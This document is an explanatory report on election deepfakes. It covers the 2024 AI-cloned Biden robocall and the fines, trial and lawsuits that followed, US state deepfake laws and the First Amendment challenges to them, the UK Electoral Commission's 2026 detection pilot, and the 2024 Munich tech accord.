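No American electoral authority has powers like those of South Korea's election commission or Brazil's electoral court, and officials have mostly pursued the people who make and send fakes. Their best chance was the Biden robocall, an automated call that played a recording to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. Telephone companies keep records of the calls they carry, and the man who ordered the robocall admitted it. Regulators, prosecutors and voters all brought cases. One telephone company settled for $1 million. A jury acquitted the man who ordered the call, and in November 2025 he was still refusing to pay anything.

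### From the script to the voters' phones

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, organised the call in about two days. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs his actions from emails, text messages and an interview. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers, for a robocall on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he sent a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made the recording with software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

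Kramer put the word "malarkey" in the script because people associate it with Biden. The voice asked Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

Kramer also spoofed the calls, meaning he made somebody else's number appear on people's phones. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer it, and he found one in campaign finance records. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group asking Democrats to write in Biden's name. Biden wasn't on the ballot because the state was holding its primary in defiance of the national party.

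The calls began at about 6:15 on Sunday evening. At 6:17 a stranger phoned the treasurer to ask about the political call he had just received. The treasurer received ten more calls by eight o'clock, and left a restaurant dinner to go home and start correcting the message.

Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m., according to the FCC. This count is the most reliable because it comes from the records of the company whose equipment made the calls. Early in the investigation, the call-monitoring service Nomorobo had estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Kramer had ordered "probably 25k" calls, and he later told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 registered Democrats. If Kramer was right about the 5,000, the system called each of them almost twice on average. Some of the calls will have reached only an answering machine.

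### Sixteen days to a company's name

The treasurer reported the calls on Monday morning to the office of the state's attorney general, John Formella. The office published a warning the same day, the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024). It advised voters to disregard the message entirely because voting in the primary did not stop anyone from voting in November. The office described the voice only as apparently artificial and asked recipients to email the time, origin and content of their calls.

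Those details mattered because a telephone call passes through a chain of companies, each of which knows which customer or carrier handed it over. Nomorobo and a similar service, YouMail, helped identify particular calls. The Industry Traceback Group, a telephone industry consortium, then traced them back to the first carrier in the chain, Lingo Telecom, which had received them from another Texas company, Life Corporation.

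On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, Formella named Life Corporation and Walter Monk as the source. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), his office ordered Life to stop breaking the state's law against voter suppression and sent subpoenas. The FCC ordered Lingo, which had already cut off Life, to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it failed to act within 48 hours.

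But Life was a supplier, and investigators still had to find its customer. In its 7 February reply to an FCC subpoena, Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, as the customer and Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. The public learned Kramer's name on 23 February, when the magician told his story to NBC News, and Kramer admitted his role three days later. He had assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The false number misled voters, but the companies in the chain could identify their customers from their own records.

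Investigators traced the robocall quickly for a case of this kind. In Slovakia, tracing got no further than a hidden Telegram account. But the New Hampshire findings still came two weeks after the primary, so the attorney general's warning was the voters' only protection.

### A fine for the telephone number

On 8 February the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers voices generated with AI. The act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and most such calls to a home require the recipient's consent. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said the ruling let state attorneys general pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages. The ruling made little difference to Kramer's case, because he had used a recording, which the act would have covered even if a human impressionist had made it.

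The fine was based on a different statute, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which makes it illegal to knowingly display misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The offence does not depend on what the caller says. The FCC found that Kramer had deliberately picked the treasurer's number and wanted voters to believe that the call came from Biden's supporters. It also found that he had meant to harm the treasurer, because he had expected the number to attract many complaints. Unlike ordinary fraud, the offence does not require a victim who relied on the lie, so the FCC did not have to show that the call had kept anyone from voting.

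Officials checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had used the treasurer's number. They started from $1,000 for each of these calls and doubled it because the conduct was intentional, harmful and egregious, for a total of $6 million. The same rate for all the calls would have come to about $19.2 million. Fortune (2024) reported that the FCC proposed the fine on 23 May 2024 and described it as its first involving generative AI. The FCC confirmed the fine in September, with one commissioner, Nathan Simington, dissenting. The cloned voice helped prove intent and justify doubling the amount, but the FCC could not have imposed this fine if Kramer had displayed his own number.

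The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo. In August 2024 the company settled, agreeing to pay $1 million, check its customers' identities more carefully and follow strict rules on verifying caller numbers.

Kramer confirmed receiving the FCC's notice, did not contest it, and has refused to pay the fine. He may never have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), which explains a Supreme Court decision of 4 June 2026 about fines on mobile phone companies. The court held that an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins, with a jury if the defendant wants one. Interest does not build up in the meantime, and the FCC's findings carry no weight at the trial. The department has five years from the date of the order to sue, so its deadline in Kramer's case is late September 2029.

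The U.S. Department of Justice has brought such suits before. In January 2021 the FCC fined Scott Rhodes $9.9 million over thousands of spoofed robocalls, some of them to people near the scenes of notorious murders. The department says it sued him eight months later and that a federal court eventually entered the penalty. A suit against Kramer would depend on whether the department thought a new trial worthwhile, and one jury has already sided with him.

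### The acquittal

New Hampshire grand juries indicted Kramer in May 2024 on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, with one count of each for each of 13 people in four counties who had received the call. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) quotes both statutes. The first forbids anyone from "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by deceptive or misleading means. The second applies to a person who places a telephone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

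Eleven counts of each kind remained by the time of the trial in Belknap County in June 2025. Kramer admitted organising the calls. According to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he testified that he had wanted to warn people about unregulated AI in campaigns and called it "my one good deed this year". He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The jury acquitted him on every count, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

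Juries don't give reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded this one. The straw poll argument had some basis, since the national party had not approved the date, but the party seated the state's delegates at its convention anyway. Kramer's claim that he was trying to raise an alarm is harder to believe, because someone doing that would normally want people to know about it. When the first news reports appeared, Kramer sent the magician a link and the message "shhhhhhh", then kept quiet for a month until the magician spoke to the press. The magician also said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

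The impersonation charge was an awkward fit because its wording suggests a caller who pretends to be a candidate on the telephone. Kramer had hired one person to make a recording and a company to dial the numbers, so prosecutors had to argue that he was legally accountable for what others did.

### What the voters' lawsuit achieved

In March 2024 three voters who had received the call joined the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan organisation that promotes voting, and its New Hampshire branch in suing Kramer and three companies. They sued under the federal Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two New Hampshire laws on political calls. One state law requires recorded messages to identify who is behind them, and the other prohibits misrepresenting a call's origin.

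Lingo left the case under a settlement in March 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting agreed to a court order two months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025). They paid no damages, but accepted duties that a court can enforce:

- A client must sign a statement for every number that it wants to display.
- Software must check that the number belongs to the client that signed for it.
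- A member of staff must listen to each recording before any calls go out.
- The companies must drop a client that spoofs numbers or intimidates voters, without a refund, and alert the authorities.

These checks might well have stopped the Biden call. The person listening would have heard a president telling his own supporters not to vote, and Kramer would have had to sign for a number that was not his. If he had lied, he would have left a signed false statement.

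Kramer never appeared in court, so he was taken to have conceded the facts alleged against him. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc found him liable on all four claims. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the telephone act and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. She tripled this to $7,500 a person, or $22,500 for all three, because he had acted knowingly. The voters could recover damages even though they had recognised the call as fake and had voted, because the laws punish the attempt.

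Saint-Marc also recommended a nationwide injunction barring Kramer from intimidating voters with robocalls, using automated calls that convincingly fake a person's voice without that person's consent, and displaying false numbers on election calls. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims involved different statutes and a lower standard of proof. Nobody objected, and McAuliffe (2025), in *Order*, approved her recommendation on 20 November.

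The ruling is a weak precedent, though the League of Women Voters called it a critical one. Kramer did not argue his side, and courts disagree on whether private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League used. Saint-Marc assumed they could without deciding the point. The case does show that a civil claim can succeed where a prosecution fails, and that older robocall laws are enough to support such a claim.

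Kramer said a few days later that he would not pay, since a jury had already acquitted him. Unlike the FCC's fine, this is a court judgment, so the plaintiffs can ask the court to enforce it.

| Proceeding | Against | Outcome | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC settlement, August 2024 | Lingo | Stricter checks on customers and numbers | $1 million |
| FCC fine, September 2024 | Kramer | Not binding unless the Justice Department wins in court | $6 million, refused |
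| Consent judgment, May 2025 | Life and Voice Broadcasting | Staff must vet every message and number | None |
| Criminal trial, June 2025 | Kramer | Acquitted on 22 counts | None |
| Default judgment, November 2025 | Kramer | Nationwide injunction | $22,500, refused |

The lasting effects fell mainly on the companies. They settled because they have addresses, licences or contracts to protect, and they can now turn away clients who ask for the same service. Formella hoped the cases would send a "strong deterrent signal" to people tempted to interfere with elections. The amount Kramer has paid is not much of a deterrent by itself, but he did have to stand trial on charges that could have brought decades in prison.

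### No federal rule for campaign deepfakes

Most other fakes are harder to prosecute than the robocall. A video on a social network has no caller number to falsify, and most election fakes attack a candidate rather than discourage people from voting. The makers may also be abroad, like the Russians whom federal agencies blamed for staged videos in the autumn of 2024.

The consumer group Public Citizen had asked the Federal Election Commission to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign adverts. In September 2024 the commission declined, saying that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban covers candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a damaging way. It would not cover an independent activist, and Kramer said he had made the calls on nobody's behalf. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who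 was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

The FCC had proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated voices and political adverts on radio and television to disclose their use of AI. AP reported in November 2025 that the agency had since shown signs of moving towards looser regulation under President Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes one of the bills before Congress, which would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human being. In September 2026 the election lawyer Matthew Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

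### The First Amendment argument

State legislatures have tried to regulate deepfakes directly, and opponents have challenged these laws in court under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, American courts normally apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly written to do so. Political speech gets the strongest protection, and speech does not lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals.

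States have more freedom to restrict speech in some areas, such as fraud and defamation. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling stations, the Supreme Court remarked that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Biden call was an easier target than most deepfakes because its central claim was a falsehood about voting procedure, and because the laws used against it mostly concerned who was calling rather than what the caller thought of a politician.

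California took on the harder cases with two laws in September 2024. Assembly Bill 2839 banned deceptive AI-generated content about elections from 120 days before a vote. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that the law allowed lawsuits against people who posted or reposted prohibited deepfakes, and that it required labels on satire. Assembly Bill 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr Reagan", sued at once. He had published a mock campaign advert with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and Governor Gavin Newsom had responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Elon Musk's company X later brought their own challenges.

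Kohls obtained a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California had hurried to pass the new rules for the presidential election, and it lost most of their benefit a month before the vote. In the final rulings, in August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. The Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) describes both laws as failing on constitutional grounds, but the platform law failed because of an ordinary statute, which Congress could amend.

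In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) struck down the ban on deceptive content on constitutional grounds, holding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. He accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but concluded that a state cannot "preemptively sterilize political content" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). California has appealed.

Legislators have no easy way to answer the objection about viewpoint. If they ban only deepfakes that harm a candidate, they favour praise over criticism, which a court may find worse than an ordinary restriction on content. Banning flattering deepfakes too, as South Korea does, treats praise and criticism alike but restricts much more speech, including a lot that harms nobody.

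### The states' answer

The states reply that voters have a right to know what they are looking at and that a deepfake released just before a vote leaves no time for a rebuttal. They also argue that their laws are narrower than critics suggest. Minnesota punishes only people who knowingly spread a deepfake intending to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Montana lets campaigns publish deepfakes if they disclose the use of AI. State Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored Montana's law, told KTVQ that it "just requires disclosure".

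Montana's law was soon challenged in court. In the last 60 days before an election, it requires a disclaimer on AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party and is meant to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, runs a political committee that posted leaflets attacking legislators' voting records. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *HLLI Sues Montana Over Restrictions on Political Speech Featuring AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes AI-generated pictures of candidates with pride flags and pronoun badges, which the committee presents as symbols of bills the candidates had supported. Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices.

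Bartel's lawyers argued that the law forced campaigners to discredit their own messages, and the lawsuit called the required disclosure unconstitutional compelled speech, according to the Kiowa County Press. One of the candidates told the Daily Montanan that the mailer was false and that its sender had broken the law. On the eve of a hearing on 21 August 2026, the commissioner moved to drop the complaints. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* presents this as a concession, but the institute represents Bartel and has an interest in describing it that way.

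In September Judge Susan Watters held that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). She barred the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee, but not against anyone else. The ruling is a setback for the states because labels were supposed to be the safe option. Other labelling laws might still survive, since Montana's applied only to unflattering content or content meant to deceive. A rule requiring the same short notice on all realistic AI-generated campaign adverts would avoid singling out criticism, although it would still compel speech.

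The leaflets also show how such laws work in practice. They contained no cloned voice or invented confession, yet the candidates Bartel had criticised filed complaints that were pending against him for months of an election year. The states' argument is much stronger for a realistic fake recording, released two days before the vote, of a candidate confessing to a crime. A law restricted to such recordings would have had a better chance than California's, and legislators could strengthen it by requiring proof that the publisher knew the recording was false.

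### Minnesota, where the ban remains

Minnesota's 2023 law goes further than Montana's because it makes spreading a deepfake a crime. It applies within 90 days of a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election. X sued in 2025. According to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, by aiforlawyers, the company argued that the law was vague, too broad, and interfered with a platform's constitutional right to decide what to publish.

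The courts have not answered that argument. A federal judge put X's constitutional claims on hold until an appeals court had dealt with an earlier challenge to the same law by Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. The judge let X's Section 230 claim proceed, but it failed on 2 December 2025 because X could not show that the law threatened the company. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Laura Provinzino found no evidence that X itself spreads deepfakes to injure a candidate or sway an election. In its own filings, X portrayed itself as indifferent to its users' motives.

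On 9 February 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the law for Franson either. She had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, which the judges thought inconsistent with an urgent need for relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ban remained enforceable because one challenger was late and another was the wrong party to challenge it, and neither decision settled whether it is constitutional. Under Provinzino's reasoning, the law also applies to ordinary users but largely not to platforms, although platforms are better able to limit how far a deepfake spreads.

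### The midterms of November 2026

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026 under synthetic media rules that differed by state. Minnesota still had a criminal ban. Montana required disclaimers from everyone except the committee that had sued. In California, court rulings in 2025 had struck down both laws passed for the previous election. President Trump had considered pressing states to stop regulating AI, and attorneys general from 36 states, including New Hampshire, had written to Congress in November 2025 to oppose any federal law overriding state regulation of AI.

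Party committees, which raise money and campaign for a party's candidates, had already begun to use synthetic media openly. When Biden announced in April 2023 that he would run again, the Republican National Committee responded with an advert showing AI-generated scenes of imagined disasters, which it labelled as AI-generated. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee went further and published a deepfake of the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, saying of a government shutdown, "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said those words to a reporter, but not on camera. A small notice on the video disclosed the use of AI.

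Existing law provides little recourse against that advert. Schumer was not up for election in 2026, so a law that protects only candidates would not apply to him. The quotation was genuine, which makes a defamation claim difficult, and a disclosure rule would require no more than the notice the committee had already supplied. Viewers might still get a false impression, because a smiling man on camera can make a remark seem more callous than it would in print. A legislator who wanted to prohibit that would have to persuade a court that the state may regulate how a party quotes its opponents.

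## Monitoring without the power to remove: the United Kingdom

New Hampshire's investigators took 16 days to name the company behind the Biden robocall, and by then the primary had been over for two weeks. The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission expects most such investigations to take weeks or months. In 2026 it instead tried to find the fakes themselves, using AI to search social media so that it could warn candidates within three hours. It could ask a platform to delete a deepfake, but the platform could refuse.

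### The Commission's powers in July 2024

At the July 2024 general election, the Commission's only general power over the content of campaign material concerned the imprint, a notice of who paid for and promoted it. The Elections Act 2022 extended imprints to online material across the UK from November 2023, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). The society campaigned for this change but accepts that imprints cannot deal with disinformation, since a post with a correct imprint can still contain a fabricated recording. According to the government's policy paper *Imprints* (2026), non-party campaigners who spent less than a set amount did not need an imprint on posts they had not paid to promote. The rule would therefore usually not have covered someone posting deepfakes from a small account without paying to promote them.

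Before the election, the Electoral Commission also published guidance for voters on judging campaign material and on which bodies to complain to. In written evidence to a House of Commons committee that December, it reported that the guidance had received just over 26,000 views during the campaign, very few in an electorate of tens of millions. The Commission had agreements that let it flag false information about the electoral process to social media companies. Its staff also found AI language models producing false information, most of which was removed after they identified it.

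Anything criminal was a matter for the police. In a House of Lords debate in May 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024), a minister argued that existing offences covered malicious election deepfakes, naming foreign interference, false communications and offences under the Representation of the People Act. That act makes it illegal to publish a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, replied in a later briefing that foreign interference is difficult to prove and does not cover deepfakes made at home. The charity added that it was unclear whether a fabricated recording counts as a false statement about a candidate.

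The government's own election security unit coordinated departments and agencies, but it could not order platforms to delete lawful posts either.

### The altered clips

Fake audio of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had circulated in late 2023. During the 2024 campaign, groups of accounts on X appeared to be working together to spread altered videos of politicians, including Wes Streeting, a senior Labour politician. The Commission said that the makers changed what the politicians seemed to say, and that other posts alongside the clips made them seem real.

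The Commission's tools were poorly suited to these clips. Its agreements with the platforms covered the electoral process, but the clips made a candidate appear to say things they had not said. An imprint would have identified the maker only if the maker had chosen to add one. The police could have investigated a false statement about a candidate's conduct, but a prosecution would have come long after polling day. In its evidence, the Commission offered its voter guidance as its response to such videos. It also suggested requiring platforms to label AI-modified content during the pre-election period when spending rules apply.

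The law was clearer about sexual deepfakes, which targeted some female candidates in 2024. Sharing them without consent was already an offence under the Online Safety Act, and legislation in 2025 made creating them an offence too.

A later case shows how little protection other politicians had. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining Reform UK, a rival party. Freeman reported it, but the police replied that it did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The false-statement offence was a poor fit because it protects candidates around an election, and no general election was under way. It also covers only statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, which may not include changing party. Freeman could still have sued for defamation, but that is expensive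 and of little use against an anonymous account.

These incidents did not dominate the 2024 campaign. In evidence to Parliament, Full Fact (2026) attributed most of the campaign's falsehoods to ordinary political spin and to stories that politicians repeated from social media.

### How the 2026 pilot worked

Scotland, Wales and many parts of England held elections on 7 May 2026. In January, Sarah Mackie, who runs the Commission's work in Scotland, expected detection software to be ready before campaigning began in late March, according to Briefly's *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*. The pilot ran from April to June, so it may have missed the first days of the campaign.

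The Electoral Commission built its search for deepfakes with the Accelerated Capability Environment, an innovation unit in the Home Office. In its launch statement, the Commission limited the search to deepfake audio and video that either misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates. Its examples were a video announcing a candidate's withdrawal and an audio clip of a candidate making offensive remarks.

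The process had four steps:

1. Software examined posts and gave suspicious ones a score for how confident it was that they were deepfakes.
2. A human analyst reviewed every post that the software flagged.
3. If the post was serious enough, staff told the candidate or party concerned, with a target of three hours from its first appearance.
4. Staff could also refer the post to the police, ask the platform to remove it, or publish a correction.

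Vijay Rangarajan, the Commission's chief executive, gave the results at a fringe discussion in October (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. The analysts judged ten of these to be seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan thought none had much effect.

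He chose three hours because that is roughly how long a post takes to go viral. In Slovakia in 2023, the clip reached Facebook and its main audience at 15:05, three hours after it appeared on Telegram. A warning by then would have let Michal Šimečka prepare a denial before most listeners had heard the clip. But the monitors would have had to be watching Telegram and to recognise a cloned voice over still photographs. Rangarajan did not report how often the pilot met its target.

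The Commission sends the warning to the candidate because it does not want to judge disputes between campaigns. If a recording shows a candidate insulting voters, the candidate can deny it without the Commission having to vouch for anyone. The Commission can publish corrections itself when the false claims are about the voting process.

The Commission promised to share its findings after the May elections, but by early December 2026 the only public results appeared to be the figures from the October discussion. They don't show how many of the ten referrals went to platforms and how many to police, whether the platforms removed anything, or how long each step took. When Eichler (2026), in *Fighting the Fakes*, asked in April how the Commission would judge the pilot, Rangarajan talked about acting quickly on false information but gave no measures of success. An evaluation would need such measures,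 preferably chosen in advance.

### False alarms

Ten posts out of 147 is about 7%, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately the software detected AI. The analysts were looking for misleading posts, and many AI-generated posts mislead nobody. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reported that, in the same elections, an independent candidate in Glasgow shared two AI-generated videos of himself meeting voters and speaking at rallies, labelled "illustrative". Software that flagged those videos would have been right that they were AI-generated, but an analyst might not have judged them misleading.

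When only ten posts in three million are serious fakes, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine posts would raise about 3,000 false alarms. If it also caught all ten fakes, an analyst would find one for roughly every 300 flagged posts reviewed. At five minutes a post, the review would take about 250 hours.

| Genuine posts wrongly flagged | False alarms in three million posts | Share of flagged posts that are serious fakes, if the detector catches all ten |
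|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 300 | 3% |
| 0.0046% (the pilot, if every other flag was a mistake) | 137 | 7% |

Even if all 137 of the other posts were mistakes, the software wrongly flagged only about one post in 22,000, which is far better than 0.1%. That would be remarkable for a technology that a government-commissioned report had described in March 2026 as in its early stages and short of training data, according to MLex's *Companies offering deepfake detection tech still face hurdles, UK report finds* (2026). The software may have discarded most posts for a simpler reason, such as not mentioning a candidate, and run the harder test only on the rest. Or the Commission may have required a very high confidence score for a flag, which keeps the list short but lets through fakes about which the software is only fairly sure.

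Genuine images can also look fake. In May some social media users suspected that AI had made a photograph of John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party. The event was real, but the party told Full Fact that someone had quickly edited the picture to lighten a billboard, which left distortions. Software might well flag such a picture, which could lead the Commission to announce wrongly that it was fake.

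### Missed fakes

The pilot's results cannot show how many fakes the software missed, because that would require checking the nearly three million posts it did not flag. If the software had missed ten serious fakes, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them. Analysts would need to check more than 750,000 posts to have a 95% chance.

It would be much cheaper to plant known deepfakes among the posts and count how many the software finds. If it found 80 of 100, the Commission could estimate that it misses about a fifth of fakes like those, although fakes from newer tools might be harder to catch. The Commission could also compare its 147 posts with an independently compiled list. If the lists hardly overlapped, both searches would probably be missing a lot.

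During the same campaign, Full Fact found a fake image of the Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin and a fake video of people in the street promising to vote for Reform or another party, Restore. Both seem to fall outside the pilot's stated scope, which covered false depictions of candidates in audio and video, but not still images or invented voters. A video of invented supporters may mislead people about a party's popularity without showing anyone who could complain.

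Other fakes would have been outside the three million posts, in private messaging groups or on platforms that give outsiders little data. The Commission complained in 2024 that companies were restricting access, citing Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to track how posts spread. *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reported that 30% of voters told the think tank Demos they had seen a deepfake or other AI content about a politician before the May elections. That figure does not show how widespread deceptive fakes were either, because the question also covered harmless and labelled material.

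### The request for takedown powers

Mackie said in January 2026 that the Commission wanted the power to demand that social media companies take a post down. At present it can only ask them to. When Eichler asked what would happen if a platform refused, Rangarajan replied that the Commission's job was to alert the right organisations, preserve the evidence and give the public accurate information about the election.

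The obvious place for a new power was the Representation of the People Bill. The House of Commons debated the amended bill on 2 September (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026), and it went to the House of Lords the next day. By late November the government had tabled almost 300 amendments, many on political finance (Picton and Hawley, *Loose ends*, 2026). Peers were still examining the bill in committee.

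According to Full Fact's October 2025 summary of the government's plans for the legislation, the Commission's maximum fine would rise from £20,000 to £500,000, it could share information with certain other authorities, and small unregistered campaigners would have to put imprints on their unpaid posts. The imprint requirement would close the gap that existed in 2024, but only where campaigners comply. None of the three changes would allow the Commission to order a removal. The government also dropped an earlier proposal for a code of conduct against campaigns that intentionally mislead the public.

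In April 2025 the Commission had asked for a more modest change, to make the offence of false statements about candidates expressly cover digitally manipulated material. Full Fact wants the Online Safety Act to require platforms to assess and reduce the risk of this offence. That would put the duty on the companies that can act fastest, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.

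On 30 November several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians and candidates. The government refused, saying there is no reliable way to tell what AI has made. This is a good argument against a ban like South Korea's, which depends on whether AI made the material. It is much weaker against a rule on impersonation, which depends on whether the candidate said the words. The candidate, witnesses and the original footage can often settle that without a detector. Amendments of this narrower kind seemed likely when PoliticsHome spoke to MPs. Azzurra Moores also defended a narrow approach, telling the Commons committee on the bill that deepfakes in general need something far bigger than an elections bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

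### The case against giving the Commission such powers

Mackie acknowledged that the software cannot always give a certain answer. A mistaken warning to a candidate wastes a phone call, but a mistaken removal order deletes somebody's lawful speech days before a vote, and an appeal may come too late to matter, as it did for the Womad posts in South Korea. Human review reduces the risk, but a three-hour target leaves analysts little time to check carefully.

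Removal orders would also draw the Commission into disputes it now avoids. It fines parties over their finances, and those parties would soon ask why it had one recording removed for hurting a candidate but left up a recording that hurt another. Rangarajan doubts that the Commission is the right body for large-scale monitoring and thinks others could do it better. Ofcom already regulates the platforms, though it has less expertise in elections.

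Supporters of a power to order removal can answer that a request achieves little if a company ignores it. No one outside the Commission and the companies knows how the platforms responded to the pilot's referrals. The power would add little if they removed those posts within an hour or two, but if they refused or took days, that would be the Commission's best evidence that it needs one.

A power restricted to procedural falsehoods would avoid most of these difficulties, since officials can check such claims against their own records. It would cover a fake withdrawal like the Irish one, the example Rangarajan uses to explain his fears, but not the altered clips of Streeting. For clips like those, Parliament could let the candidate apply to a judge, who would hear both sides and give reasons. That would be slower, but the Commission's early warning would let the candidate apply sooner.

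## Agreements with platforms: the Munich accord, South Africa and the European Union

In 2024 most electoral authorities, like the United Kingdom's, could ask a platform to delete a deepfake, but the platform could refuse. Some tried to agree with the companies in advance on how they would handle such requests. The companies also made their own promises, most prominently in Munich that February. In the European Union, platforms faced heavy fines for breaking the law, but much of how that law applied to synthetic media was set out in guidance they could decline to follow.

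### What each side gave

William Bird, director of Media Monitoring Africa, said the platforms "have all the power" (Emett, 2024). His non-profit organisation negotiated with them alongside South Africa's electoral commission. An agreement does not reduce that power, but it can save time. Slovakia's media regulator had to contact the companies while the Šimečka clip was already spreading. An authority with an agreement knows whom to contact, and the company has promised to deal with its reports first. Brazil's electoral court has less need to bargain because it can order removals.

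In return, the companies got vetted reports and good publicity, and they conceded little. According to SAnews' *IEC partners with social media giants* (2023), South Africa's framework did not require them to share confidential user data, and any action they took on a post would follow their own policies.

### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024 executives from eight companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, announced an accord at the Munich Security Conference. Twelve more companies signed, including Elon Musk's X, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The total later reached 27. The first 20, listed in Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, included ElevenLabs, whose software had cloned Biden's voice less than a month earlier. Midjourney, one of the image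 generators used to make Prabowo's cartoon avatar, was not among them.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) applies to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates, election officials or other important figures in an election. It also applies to such material when it gives voters false information about when, where or how to vote.

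The companies made eight commitments. They agreed to develop tools for marking and recognising AI-generated material, assess their own models for risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms and respond to it. They also agreed to share methods with one another, publish their policies, consult civil society and help educate the public.

The commitments were loosely worded. The companies promised to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content, and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated material "as appropriate". Even a brief search that found nothing would have met the commitment on detection.

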